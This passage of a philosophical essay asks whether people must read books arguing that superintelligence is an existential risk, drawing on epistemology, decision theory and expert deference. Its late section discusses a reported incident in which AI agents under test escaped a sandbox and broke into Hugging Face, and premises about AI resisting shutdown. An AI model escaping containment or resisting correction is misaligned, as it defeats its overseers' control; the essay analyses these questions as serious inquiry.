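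Fantl thinks Ballantyne pays too much attention to specific answers like these. He says a person's total evidence can make it reasonable to reject an argument whose mistake she can't find, as with the trick proofs. Ballantyne seems to accept this sort of reply to the Flat Earth Society, but he doubts that people's evidence is often so strong on questions they seriously argue about. Fantl is more optimistic, and says the only way to find out is to look at the total evidence case by case. Here, Martin's total evidence would have to show that the danger is negligible. Ruth looked for evidence like that and didn't find any.

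### Evidence a person should have had

Ballantyne's argument concerns people who realise, or ought to suspect, that they are missing something. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks unseen evidence can also undermine the belief of someone who doesn't know it exists. In *Should have known* (2017), he says that a person should have known something if she didn't know it and other people could legitimately expect her to be in a position that required knowing it.

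Goldberg's example, which Matheson retells in *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations*, is about a couple who keep a shopping list on the fridge. Jackie read the list three days ago, when it had only apples on it. She goes to the shop without looking again and believes they need only apples, but the list now includes milk. Jill is annoyed with Jackie for not looking. She also thinks Jackie had no right to her belief about the apples, and Goldberg agrees.

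On Goldberg's view, a person can lose her justification for a belief because of evidence she has never seen. He calls this normative defeat and credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Jennifer Lackey. It happens when the belief fits the evidence she has, but others are entitled to expect her to have gathered more, and the extra evidence, added to what she has, would leave the belief unsupported. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Simion 2024) gives the example of a doctor who still thinks that stress causes stomach ulcers because she hasn't kept up with the research on bacteria. Her patients are entitled to expect her to have kept up, so on Goldberg's view she isn't justified.

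Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, discusses a version that allows for degrees. If E is the evidence someone has and E* is the evidence she should also have had, then:

justified confidence ≤ the lower of (confidence supported by E) and (confidence supported by E and E* together)

Suppose a minister's briefings justify him in being 99 percent sure that AI poses no serious danger. Suppose also that he should have learned what is in the books, and that this would have justified him in being only 80 percent sure. Then he is justified in being at most 80 percent sure, even though he has never opened them. If the books were so bad that reading them would justify 99.9 percent confidence, he would still be justified in being only 99 percent sure.

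On Goldberg's view, the minister's failure to read a book he should have read makes his dismissal unjustified only if the book would have made a difference. People who think the book is worthless will say it wouldn't have, so his accuser has to defend its argument as well as point out that he hasn't read it.

Benton finds it odd that unseen evidence should have this effect. One would expect the minister's justification to fall when he reads the book, but according to the formula it has already fallen by then. Benton suggests that Goldberg might say it falls partway before the minister reads the book and the rest of the way when he does, but then Goldberg would have to explain how far it falls each time.

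### Who should know what is in the books

In *Normative expectations in epistemology*, Goldberg (2021) lists several kinds of expectation that might matter, including professional, institutional and moral ones, and the expectation that someone has consulted experts. These expectations give quite different results for different people.

Few people could reasonably expect an ordinary voter to have read Bostrom, since her one vote has to cover schools, taxes, hospitals and everything else. If her country held a referendum on banning superintelligence, other citizens might expect her to have heard the main argument on each side, but she could get that from a decent leaflet.

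A columnist takes on the duty when he chooses his subject. If he writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is nonsense, his readers can expect him to have read it or to admit that he hasn't. Many philosophers hold that people shouldn't flatly assert what they don't know, and Benton points out that anyone who asserts something is open to the complaint that he should have known better. But Benton also warns that a reasonable expectation isn't always a duty. If a professor always returns her referee reports within a week, people may reasonably expect the next one just as soon, but she breaks no rule by taking ten days. Likewise, readers may expect a columnist known for reading everything to have read Bostrom, but he has no duty to do so before writing about an unrelated subject such as football.

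How well AI researchers should know the argument depends on their work. Someone who makes speech recognition faster may have no professional reason to know it, while the head of safety at a company trying to build superintelligence should know it very well. She doesn't need to have read the books, because Goldberg's condition is about evidence and she may have found better versions of the argument in academic papers.

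A researcher who has read the books would still have to keep up with the arguments. Goldberg describes a lawyer called Minh who masters the law on a case, and a year later accepts a trusted colleague's mistaken assurance that nothing has changed. Minh has good reason to believe him, but it is her job to check. A safety researcher who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and has since relied on colleagues who tell her there is nothing new is in much the same position.

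A technology minister should know the argument, but his officials can read the books for him. The public can expect him to have consulted competent people, including some who are worried, and to have let them tell him bad news. If he told his staff to leave the subject out of his briefings, he can't defend himself by saying that nothing in them alarmed him.

This makes a belief's justification depend on what people may expect of one another, and Simion thinks social expectations are too unreliable for that. She imagines a society with no practice of sharing information about sexual assault. Goldberg's account seems to imply that people there could disregard what victims say and still justifiably believe that the attackers are innocent, which is plainly wrong. By the same reasoning, AI companies could free their staff from any duty to know the case for existential risk just by making it normal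 to ignore it. Goldberg can reply that moral expectations would remain. People whose lives may be at stake can expect some care from those building AI, even if their companies don't normally require it. This seems a better basis for the researcher's duty than professional habit, but it needs a moral standard that doesn't come from social practices.

### The evidentialist reply

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in 1985. According to their evidentialism, a person's attitude towards a claim is justified at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence she has then. How she got the evidence makes no difference. They accepted the awkward consequence that, in words Matheson quotes, "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

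On this view, Jackie's belief about the apples is justified, and her failure to look in the fridge is a different kind of fault. Feldman agrees that finding new evidence is sometimes the best thing to do. Whether people should do it depends on what else they could be doing and what they care about, so he regards it as a practical or moral question. The minister's opinion could then be reasonable given his briefings, and he could still deserve to be fired for not asking for better ones.

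Matheson, who defends evidentialism, has a good example against Goldberg. Lenny is a lawyer who believes, on the evidence he has, that his clients are liable. He hasn't done his research, which would have turned up overwhelming evidence that they aren't. The clients leave a message dismissing him, then ring back and tell the receptionist to ignore it. Lenny hears about neither call. On Goldberg's account, Lenny's belief becomes justified when the clients stop expecting anything of him and unjustified again when they change their minds. It is hard to believe that calls he doesn't know about could change whether his belief is justified.

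Matheson accepts that there is something wrong with a belief that comes from careless inquiry. He calls a belief robustly justified if it fits the person's evidence and she has gathered evidence responsibly. Suppose two economists, Kat and Pat, have the job of assessing a tax plan. Kat spends a month on it while Pat watches the World Cup. Pat then overhears Kat's conclusion in a bar and believes it. Both know that the plan will add to the deficit, but only Kat has robust justification. Goldberg's theory doesn't account for this difference, because in this case the extra work wouldn't have turned up anything to undermine Pat's belief.

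Simion also thinks these failings are not merely moral. Her example is Mary, whose husband works late, comes home smelling of floral perfume and keeps having coffee with a colleague called Alice. Mary trusts him completely. There may be nothing morally wrong with trusting one's husband, but Mary isn't justified in believing he is faithful. The verdict is convincing, but it is a weak objection to Feldman, who can say that the perfume is part of the evidence Mary already has.

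Simion has a more useful pair of cases for judging people who don't read. Two detectives visit a crime scene. Greg glances around, finds nothing and doesn't believe that the butler did it. Dave searches thoroughly and finds conclusive proof that the butler, his friend, did it, but he doesn't believe it either. Both are bad detectives, but Dave also resists evidence he has. Martin is more like Greg. He can't be resisting Russell's answer about the off switch, because he doesn't know Russell gave one.

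These philosophers disagree less than it may appear. Martin's evidence includes the fact that a leading computer scientist wrote a book arguing for the danger, and an evidentialist has to count that. Similarly, Matheson says that Jackie presumably knows the list often changes within three days, which already makes it less clear that her belief fits her evidence. Ballantyne's argument can therefore count against Martin's confidence even if Feldman and Conee are right about justification. They disagree with Goldberg mainly about people like Minh, who have good reason to think that they aren't missing anything.

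Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, acknowledges that normative defeat is a minority view but argues that the alternatives are uncomfortable too. Harman thought that unseen evidence can stop a person from knowing something while leaving her belief justified. Goldberg thinks this compromise fails, so philosophers must either accept that unseen evidence can remove justification or explain why it seems to remove knowledge. Criticism of Martin doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because Martin knows about the books.

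Ruth's position is easier. *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* defends a revised evidentialism on which a person must hold the view that fits her evidence only if she wants to settle the question or has a duty to. Ruth's job is to get the garden centres' wages right, so until her brother started asking, she could leave the question of superintelligence alone without being irrational.

### Clifford's shipowner

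The classic argument for a duty to inquire is about a man who did have to settle a question. W. K. Clifford presented it to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club, on 11 April 1876 (Bivona, *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*), and published it the following year.

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that wasn't very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely many times, that he can trust in Providence, and that suspecting the builders would be ungenerous. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths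 and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had reached port. Clifford is equally critical of people who protect a belief by deliberately avoiding books that might make them doubt it.

Clifford's story doesn't distinguish Goldberg's view from Feldman's, because the shipowner already has evidence that the ship is unsafe, so his belief fails even the evidentialist test. If an honest and competent harbour master had told him the ship was sound, and nobody had raised any doubts, his belief would have fit his evidence. But with hundreds of lives at stake, he should arguably still have paid for a survey. Feldman can say that the belief was justified and that sailing without a survey was wrong, though only the second judgment matters to the emigrants.

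The duty to inquire is strongest for people in the shipowner's position. He decides whether the ship sails, other people will drown if he is wrong, and he gains by believing that it is safe. The head of an AI company fits this description closely, and a minister who could regulate the company fits most of it. Ruth doesn't own a ship, though she might be a passenger. Passengers have an interest in somebody surveying the ship, but nobody expects them to learn to inspect hulls.

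A ship's surveyor, however, can find out whether the planks are rotten, whereas someone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares learns what they think and why, but may be no nearer to knowing whether they are right. The company head who wants to do what Clifford asks will have to do more than read, perhaps by paying people to look for faults in his systems and listening when they find some.

Clifford's standard applies to alarm as well. Ruth's brother would need better grounds than a video to tell emigrants that their ship was certain to sink, because some of them might give up their passage and, with it, their savings.

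### The Courtier's Reply

An obvious objection to any duty to read is that the reading would never end. After Bostrom there is Russell, then Yudkowsky and Soares, their online supplement, the critics, and the replies to the critics. Endre Begby, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University, points out that people pursue many inquiries at once, which compete for limited time and attention. A principled version of the objection is that some books don't need reading because nothing in them could matter.

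The biologist and blogger P. Z. Myers wrote the best-known form of this version in 2006. Richard Dawkins had just published *The God Delusion*, and reviewers complained that he hadn't read enough theology. Myers answered with a parody set in "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which a courtier complains that Dawkins calls the emperor naked without having studied Count Roderigo of Seville's discourses on the leather of the emperor's boots. Atheists have called this sort of complaint the Courtier's Reply ever since.

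Myers has a point, because treatises about the emperor's boots all assume that the boots exist. If someone has good reason to think they don't, reading about the leather won't help. Similarly, nobody has to study what Mars means in the seventh house before rejecting astrology.

But unread work isn't always irrelevant. A blog post called *The Courtier's Reply* (2011) says that Myers's defence is legitimate only if the material the critic hasn't read is irrelevant to his reasons for rejecting the belief. *Is the Emperor Naked?* (2013) gives Dawkins's "Ultimate 747 gambit" as an example of such reasons. Dawkins argues that anyone capable of designing the universe must be at least as complex, and so at least as improbable, as the universe itself. Many theologians hold that God has no parts and isn't complex. They may be wrong or even talking nonsense, but they are denying one of Dawkins's premises,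 so he can't dismiss their work as irrelevant.

The same test works for the AI books. If Martin thinks that no machine could ever be much cleverer than a person, he can skip the discussion of how a superintelligence would spend its spare resources, which only matters if there could be one, but not the reasons for thinking that people could build one. If he says instead that you can always pull the plug, the relevant pages are Russell's discussion of the off switch, which he can find with the index.

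This greatly reduces how much a critic is obliged to read. To reject an argument for a particular reason, she needs to know what its defenders say about that reason, which may take an afternoon. If their answer is weak, she doesn't have to search the other books for a better one unless someone competent tells her where to find it. To claim that a whole book contains no good argument, she has to read much more of it.

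The child in Andersen's story also has the advantage over Martin of being able to see the emperor. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Martin's feeling that the danger is absurd isn't much like seeing that a man is naked. If his only reason for not reading the books is that they must be nonsense, he is assuming what he needs to show. A believer could use the same excuse to avoid reading *The God Delusion*, in which Dawkins complains about people who obey a warning not to open a book like his.

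People who accept the argument can also make the courtier's reply, which dismisses a critic for not having read enough. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to stand on its own, so a critic who has read it carefully and found a gap is entitled to an answer. If the online supplement fills the gap, the argument's defenders can show her the relevant page. It would be unfair to make her read the whole supplement first.

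## How much reading is worth the time

Someone who has no duty to read a book may still gain by reading it. How much she gains depends on what she might do differently afterwards, and she has to weigh that against other uses of her time. Decision theorists treat this like any other choice that takes resources and has an uncertain benefit. They start from a theorem that looking at evidence is never a mistake if it takes no time, money or effort.

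### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem in a three-page note in 1967, though others had the idea before him. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) points out that Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey left a similar proof among his papers.

Good considers someone who has to choose between several acts and can first make an observation for free. He assumes she updates her credences by Bayes' theorem and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For her, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away, and a higher one if there is any chance that what she sees will change her choice.

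Write *a* for an act, *h* for a hypothesis about the world, *e* for a possible observation and U for utility. Then:

Choosing now = max over *a* of Σₑ Σₕ P(*h* and *e*) × U(*a*, *h*)

Looking first = Σₑ max over *a* of Σₕ P(*h* and *e*) × U(*a*, *h*)

The two lines differ only in the position of "max", which means picking the act that makes whatever follows it as large as possible. Someone who chooses now must pick one act to cover every observation she might have made, while someone who looks first can pick a different act for each. She can still pick the same act every time, so her expected result is at least as good. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that can set a separate tax regime for each American state. If it picks the best regime for each state, the country ends up with at least as much as it would under any single regime.

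She can still be unlucky. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so he stays in. If he learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and he goes. But if it turns out to be windy, he gets only 6, when he would have had 8 if he hadn't checked. The theorem is about what he can expect before he checks. He has a two-thirds chance of a choice worth 10 and a one-third chance of one worth 8, which averages about 9.3, compared with 8 if he doesn't check.

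Bostrom's book consists mostly of arguments, and it isn't obvious that an argument is an observation. In the standard theory, a rational person already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so an argument could never teach her anything. Pettigrew avoids this problem by adopting Ian Hacking's 1967 suggestion to treat reasoning as another way of ruling out possibilities. He describes a student checking whether a formula is true in all four rows of a truth table. The rows could come out in sixteen ways, so the student starts with a credence of 1/16 that all four are true. His credence doubles with each row that comes out true, and he is certain after the fourth. On this view, someone who follows Bostrom's reasoning about the 32 paperclips has learned something, although Bostrom did no experiment.

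### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

Ahmed and Salow point out that reading takes time and money and means giving up other opportunities. They say that Good doesn't advise anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

Good's proof also assumes, as Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge*, that the person is certain she will respond correctly to what she learns and then choose well. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who should avoid observing anything, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A tired amateur reading a persuasive book has a milder form of the same problem, and Alexander's learned helplessness is a policy for people who know they have it.

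Authors also choose which evidence to include. Suppose a book describes twelve AI systems that pursued goals their makers never intended. If the author found them by examining fifteen systems picked at random, that is alarming. If the author searched thousands of reports for the twelve best stories, they tell a reader much less, because anyone could find twelve even if such failures were rare. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the book would be to contain the same stories if its conclusion were false. When the author is a skilled advocate, that is often quite likely. Critics also choose examples that help their case, as Cegłowski did with Hawking's cat.

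Good's theorem still holds when an author selects the evidence. A reader who knows how the author chose the stories can allow for it, and then she can't expect to lose by reading them. The stories can mislead her if she takes them at face value. Reading an opponent as well is an easy protection, since he has every reason to mention what the author left out.

Philosophers have found stranger exceptions. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of sixty directions. If the hand is at 53, an observer can only tell that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes more confident that the number is even, and she is wrong. If the hand is at an even number, she will lean towards odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet on either odd or even that pays a dollar if she is right. Without looking she won't bet, but if she looks she will always choose the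 losing bet. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) constructs related cases in which looking is sure to make a rational person more confident of something, whether or not it is true. These examples depend on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is.

Another exception might apply to Ruth. When she says she doesn't know, she may mean that she has no exact credence, only a range such as 0.01 to 0.3. Some decision theories permit a person with such a range to refuse free evidence, and some even require it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) favours the theories that only permit refusal.

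### A worked example

The main difficulty is usually time, though, so it helps to estimate how much reading a book is worth. Nadia advises a technology minister and can recommend an inspection of AI companies, which would cost 1 unit. If the argument for existential risk is sound, the inspection averts a loss of 20 units, and otherwise it achieves nothing. She should therefore recommend it if her credence that the argument is sound is above 1/20, or 0.05. Her credence is 0.02, so she plans to leave the inspection out of her advice.

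Suppose she is a fairly good judge, who would find the book convincing with probability 0.8 if the argument is sound and 0.1 if it isn't. If she reads it and finds it convincing, her credence should become:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

That is well above 0.05, so she would change her advice. There is a 1.6 percent chance that the argument is sound and she finds it convincing, which gains 19 units. There is a 9.8 percent chance that it is unsound and she finds it convincing anyway, which wastes 1 unit. Before she opens the book, then, reading it is worth:

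0.016 × 19 − 0.098 × 1 ≈ 0.21 units

If a unit is £1,000 and the book takes ten hours, reading it is worth about £21 an hour to Nadia, and she might reasonably do something else. If a unit is £1 million, reading the book is worth about £206,000, and she should make time for it.

Now suppose she is a poorer judge and would find the book convincing half the time even if its argument were unsound. Finding it convincing would then raise her credence only to about 0.03. She wouldn't recommend the inspection whatever she thought of the book, so reading it is worth nothing for this decision. With the other figures unchanged, the same is true whenever her chance of being convinced by an unsound argument is above about 31 percent.

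The value of zero assumes that Nadia knows how easily she is taken in. If she forgot this and recommended the inspection whenever she liked the book, she would waste a unit so often that reading it would leave her about 0.19 units worse off, on average, than not reading it.

Where a person starts matters as well. Here is what would happen if the others had Nadia's decision to make and her better judgment:

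| Reader | Credence before reading | If the book convinces | If it doesn't | Value of reading, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Nadia | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Ruth's brother | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 |

Martin would reject the inspection whatever he thought of the book. Ruth and her brother would both recommend the inspection, although Ruth would come close to changing her mind if the book disappointed her. Reading helps only people whose starting credence is between about 0.007 and 0.19, and it helps most at exactly 0.05, where it is worth about 0.67 units. So someone with a strong opinion on either side can often truthfully say that the book wouldn't change what she does. But this takes her starting credence for granted. Martin can't defend his credence of one in a thousand by saying that, if it is right,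 he doesn't need to check it.

Influence can matter as much as judgment. Suppose the companies would ignore most of what the inspectors told them, so the inspection would avert a loss of only 5 units. Nadia would then need a credence above 0.2 to recommend it. Reading the book could raise her credence to at most 0.14, so it would be worth nothing to her. Most people have far less influence over AI companies than a minister's adviser does, which is probably Ruth's best reason for not reading the books.

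A book can also be worthless on its own but worth reading as part of a series. If the poorer judge read three books with separate arguments and found all three convincing, her credence would reach about 0.08. The three together are worth about 0.07 units to her, but any one or two of them are worth nothing. In practice, Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares share so much of their argument that the third book would add much less than it does in this example. Under Pettigrew's rule, a person who cares only about her decision should stop gathering evidence when she lacks the resources to get any that might change it.

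She may also care about having accurate beliefs, apart from the decision. Pettigrew also presents Graham Oddie's 1997 result that, under similar conditions, free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences. So curiosity is a reason to read even when the reading has no practical use, but it is also a reason to read about other subjects.

### Whether a summary will do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks many people greatly overestimate how much they take in when they read a serious book slowly. In *Reading books vs. engaging with them* (2021), he guesses how much of a 500-page book he understands and retains after different kinds of effort. He gets 10 percent in a few seconds from the title and the sentence or two people usually use to introduce the book. Three hours of skimming brings this to 12 percent, and sixteen hours of slow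 reading brings it to 15.

Two hours with reviews and discussions, preferably including the author's replies, gets him to 25 percent without opening the book. Sixteen hours on a dispute between the author and the critics gets him to 33 percent, if he looks up the passages they disagree about, checks footnotes and writes down who is being fairer. To reach 50 percent, he has to write his own summary of every main point, with the best counterargument and his own verdict, which takes 50 to 100 hours.

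By these figures, reviews add fifteen percentage points in two hours, while slow reading adds five points in sixteen hours. The figures are one man's guesses about himself, and he says they apply to people reading outside their own field. He is also estimating how much he retains, and remembering a book might not help Nadia with what she needs to do, which is tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Still, his advice to follow the dispute seems right for her, because a critic may show her a gap she would have missed. If reading both sides cut her chance of falling for an unsound argument from 50 percent to 10 percent, the book would go from worthless to worth reading.

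Chapin argues in *Books are subjectivity-merging devices, not efficient information transfer devices* that someone who absorbs facts efficiently but without much context mostly gets the impression of knowing something. Ruth, who has read only Kraus's review, may be in that position.

A summary is most useful for finding out where one disagrees. Suppose Nadia reads a two-page summary and gives the four premises of the argument these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

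- People will build a superintelligence: 0.9
- Its goals will differ from the ones its makers intended: 0.7
- Those goals will give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown: 0.8
- Humans won't be able to correct it: 0.04

The product of these is about 0.02, her starting credence. Even if she read three hundred pages and became certain of the first three premises, the product would rise only to 0.04, and she still wouldn't recommend the inspection. She would recommend it if reading one chapter raised her credence in the last premise from 0.04 to just over 0.1. She should therefore read about whether people could correct a superintelligence and skip the chapters on whether anyone will build one.

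The summary isn't enough for that last premise. It may give her the claim and a comparison or two, but a summariser cuts the reasons behind them, which she needs. She could read Russell on the off switch, then Yudkowsky and Soares on why people may get only one attempt, then a critic who thinks they would get many. In *Honesty about reading*, Karnofsky recommends a similar habit of skimming most things and reading selected parts carefully. When people urged him to review *The Dawn of Everything*, a new history of humanity, he published what he called a "Book non-review".

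This can go wrong if the summary leaves out the premise Nadia would have rejected. An admirer of the 2025 book might not have listed the two unstated premises that The Argument's reviewer found, so comparing a supporter's summary with a critic's is a reasonable check. The premises also depend on one another. How hard it would be to correct a superintelligence depends partly on how strongly it resists, so Nadia may have to go back a chapter, though she will then know what she is looking for.

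### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a loss of 20 units is absurdly small for human extinction. If the inspection would instead avert a loss of 20 million units, it would be worth its cost at any credence above one in 20 million. Martin's credence is far above that, and would remain so even if he read the book and thought it was rubbish. With stakes this large, the calculation implies that he should pay for the inspection at once, and it gives him no reason to examine the argument first.

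*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue about this difficulty, which Yudkowsky had named two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay him the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected return is about 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, and he hands over the wallet.

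Something has gone wrong in this reasoning, because anyone can make the mugger's offer and can always name a bigger number. An author could do the same on a book's cover. If the size of a threat were reason enough to read about it, people would have to read every book that predicted a big enough disaster.

Pascal comes close to a good answer early in the dialogue, when the mugger is still offering money. He says there may be one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times what is in the wallet, but a much smaller chance of getting back two thousand times. Baumann (2009) observes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

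The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this rule, often called a leverage penalty, which gives a claim that one person can affect an enormous number of others a correspondingly tiny starting probability. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people ignore such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, which is sensible when an estimate multiplies a huge number by a guess.

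None of these answers has ended the debate, but people can refuse the mugger without knowing which is right. Whether they can refuse to read the AI books on the same grounds depends on how likely they think extinction is, and why. The 10 percent chance that Soares cites may be wrong, but a chance that high would justify a precaution even if far fewer lives were at stake. A reader who distrusts astronomical numbers can also count only the people alive now. If she accepts anything like the 10 percent, her situation differs from the mugging because the argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability. If she gives the argument one chance in a quadrillion, and only because she can't rule it out completely, then the size of the catastrophe is no reason for her to read further.

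Even someone who takes the danger seriously can face the problem again when she asks what she herself could do. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint. This mugger relies on existential risk research rather than magic, and on the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* defends work on such risks by comparing it with voting, where each person also has a very small chance of changing the result. The comparison is fair when many people share a job and there is some basis for estimating what each contributes. Voting meets the second condition because anyone can look up how often elections are close. Suppose Ruth wonders whether to read all three books so that she can write a better letter to her member of parliament. If the letter had a one-in-a-billion chance of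 saving eight billion people, she could expect to save eight lives, and she ought to read the books. But she has no record of such letters to consult. The true figure could be one in a trillion, or the letter could do harm, so she isn't obliged to spend a month reading on the basis of a number she made up.

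## Relying on prominent thinkers who disagree

Someone who decides that the books aren't worth her time usually relies on a person who seems to know more than she does. Philosophers call it deference when someone adopts a belief because a person she judges more competent holds it. Ruth's brother now cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and says that it might kill everyone. Martin has replaced his podcast with a better source, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

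Hinton and LeCun are both experts on AI. El Destape's *Está delirando* points out that they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, who is as worried as Hinton. Ruth's brother and Martin can't follow the work that won the prize, and each has picked the expert who agrees with him.

### The argument over insiders

A public dispute over whom to believe about AI broke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned on the 8th after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10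 percent. The next evening Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI researchers supported the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

Some press coverage made these statements sound firmer than they were. The Korea Times' list of key facts attributes to Hubinger the claim that Anthropic estimates the risk at more than 10 percent. But his post, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, presents the estimate as his own, with the words "I personally think". Coxon was talking about future systems, and *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now. Hinton's 10 percent should be cited with his own caveats. In the longer version of his answer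 in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also says that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and on CNN he has called such figures wild guesses based on gut feeling.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks journalists believed the insiders far too readily. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball says he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger got his number. An essay in the British magazine Prospect similarly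 complains that interviewers greet people in the industry with amazement and treat critics as token sceptics.

The standfirst of Ball's article goes further and claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. His examples show only that a job at an AI company doesn't by itself qualify someone to say how humanity might end. Coxon is still qualified to say what his colleagues think, because he worked with them and Ball didn't.

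Talking Points Memo quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a disconcerting and plausible account of the thinking inside the two companies. A layperson can likewise accept some of an expert's claims and doubt others.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Few laypeople know as much about AI as Marcus does, and they need some other way of deciding which expert to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig once argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. He compares the layperson to a juror with two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was really there and how good his eyesight is. For experts, Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

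1. The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Whether other experts agree with them.
3. What third parties think of their competence, including the people who award degrees and prizes.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The experts' arguments are less useful to a layperson than they look, because only another expert can check most of the steps. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never rebuts those answers, the first probably knows more. But he warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show that the speaker is practiced.

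The Hugging Face break-in is a fair test because both sides have discussed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames OpenAI's sandboxes, or test environments, for not being properly sealed. El Destape reports him as saying that the agents did what their makers had designed them to do and that better security would have prevented the break-in. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell making a similar argument, and adds that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

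All this may be true, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. They never said that the machines would be malicious. An agent that breaks into another company's computers because that helps with its task is a small example of what they fear. They also expect later systems to be much harder to contain, and Martin can't tell from a leak in this sandbox whether a better one would hold them. The switch isn't very reassuring either. Singal notes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI didn't know anything had happened until Hugging Face told it.

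Coxon does no better with the same incident, because he doesn't explain how a break-in at a software company could lead to the death of everyone on Earth. A careful layperson who followed this exchange would have learned only that OpenAI's security was poor, which both sides accept.

### When ten experts count as one

Goldman's second source is agreement among other experts. He shows that whether ten experts who agree should count for more than one depends on how the other nine came to agree.

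Suppose Ruth, whose credence in the books' conclusion is 0.2, learns that an expert accepts it. She thinks he would be three times as likely to accept it if it were true as if it were false. Her odds were 1 to 4, so she multiplies them by 3 and gets 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43.

Then she hears that a second expert agrees. Write H for the conclusion, X for the first expert's accepting it and Y for the second's accepting it. Together they multiply her odds by:

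[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction is 3. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, he is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1/1 and Ruth stays at 0.43. She would stay there however many people copied the first expert. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower who goes along with the guru only 80 percent of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right, contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1.

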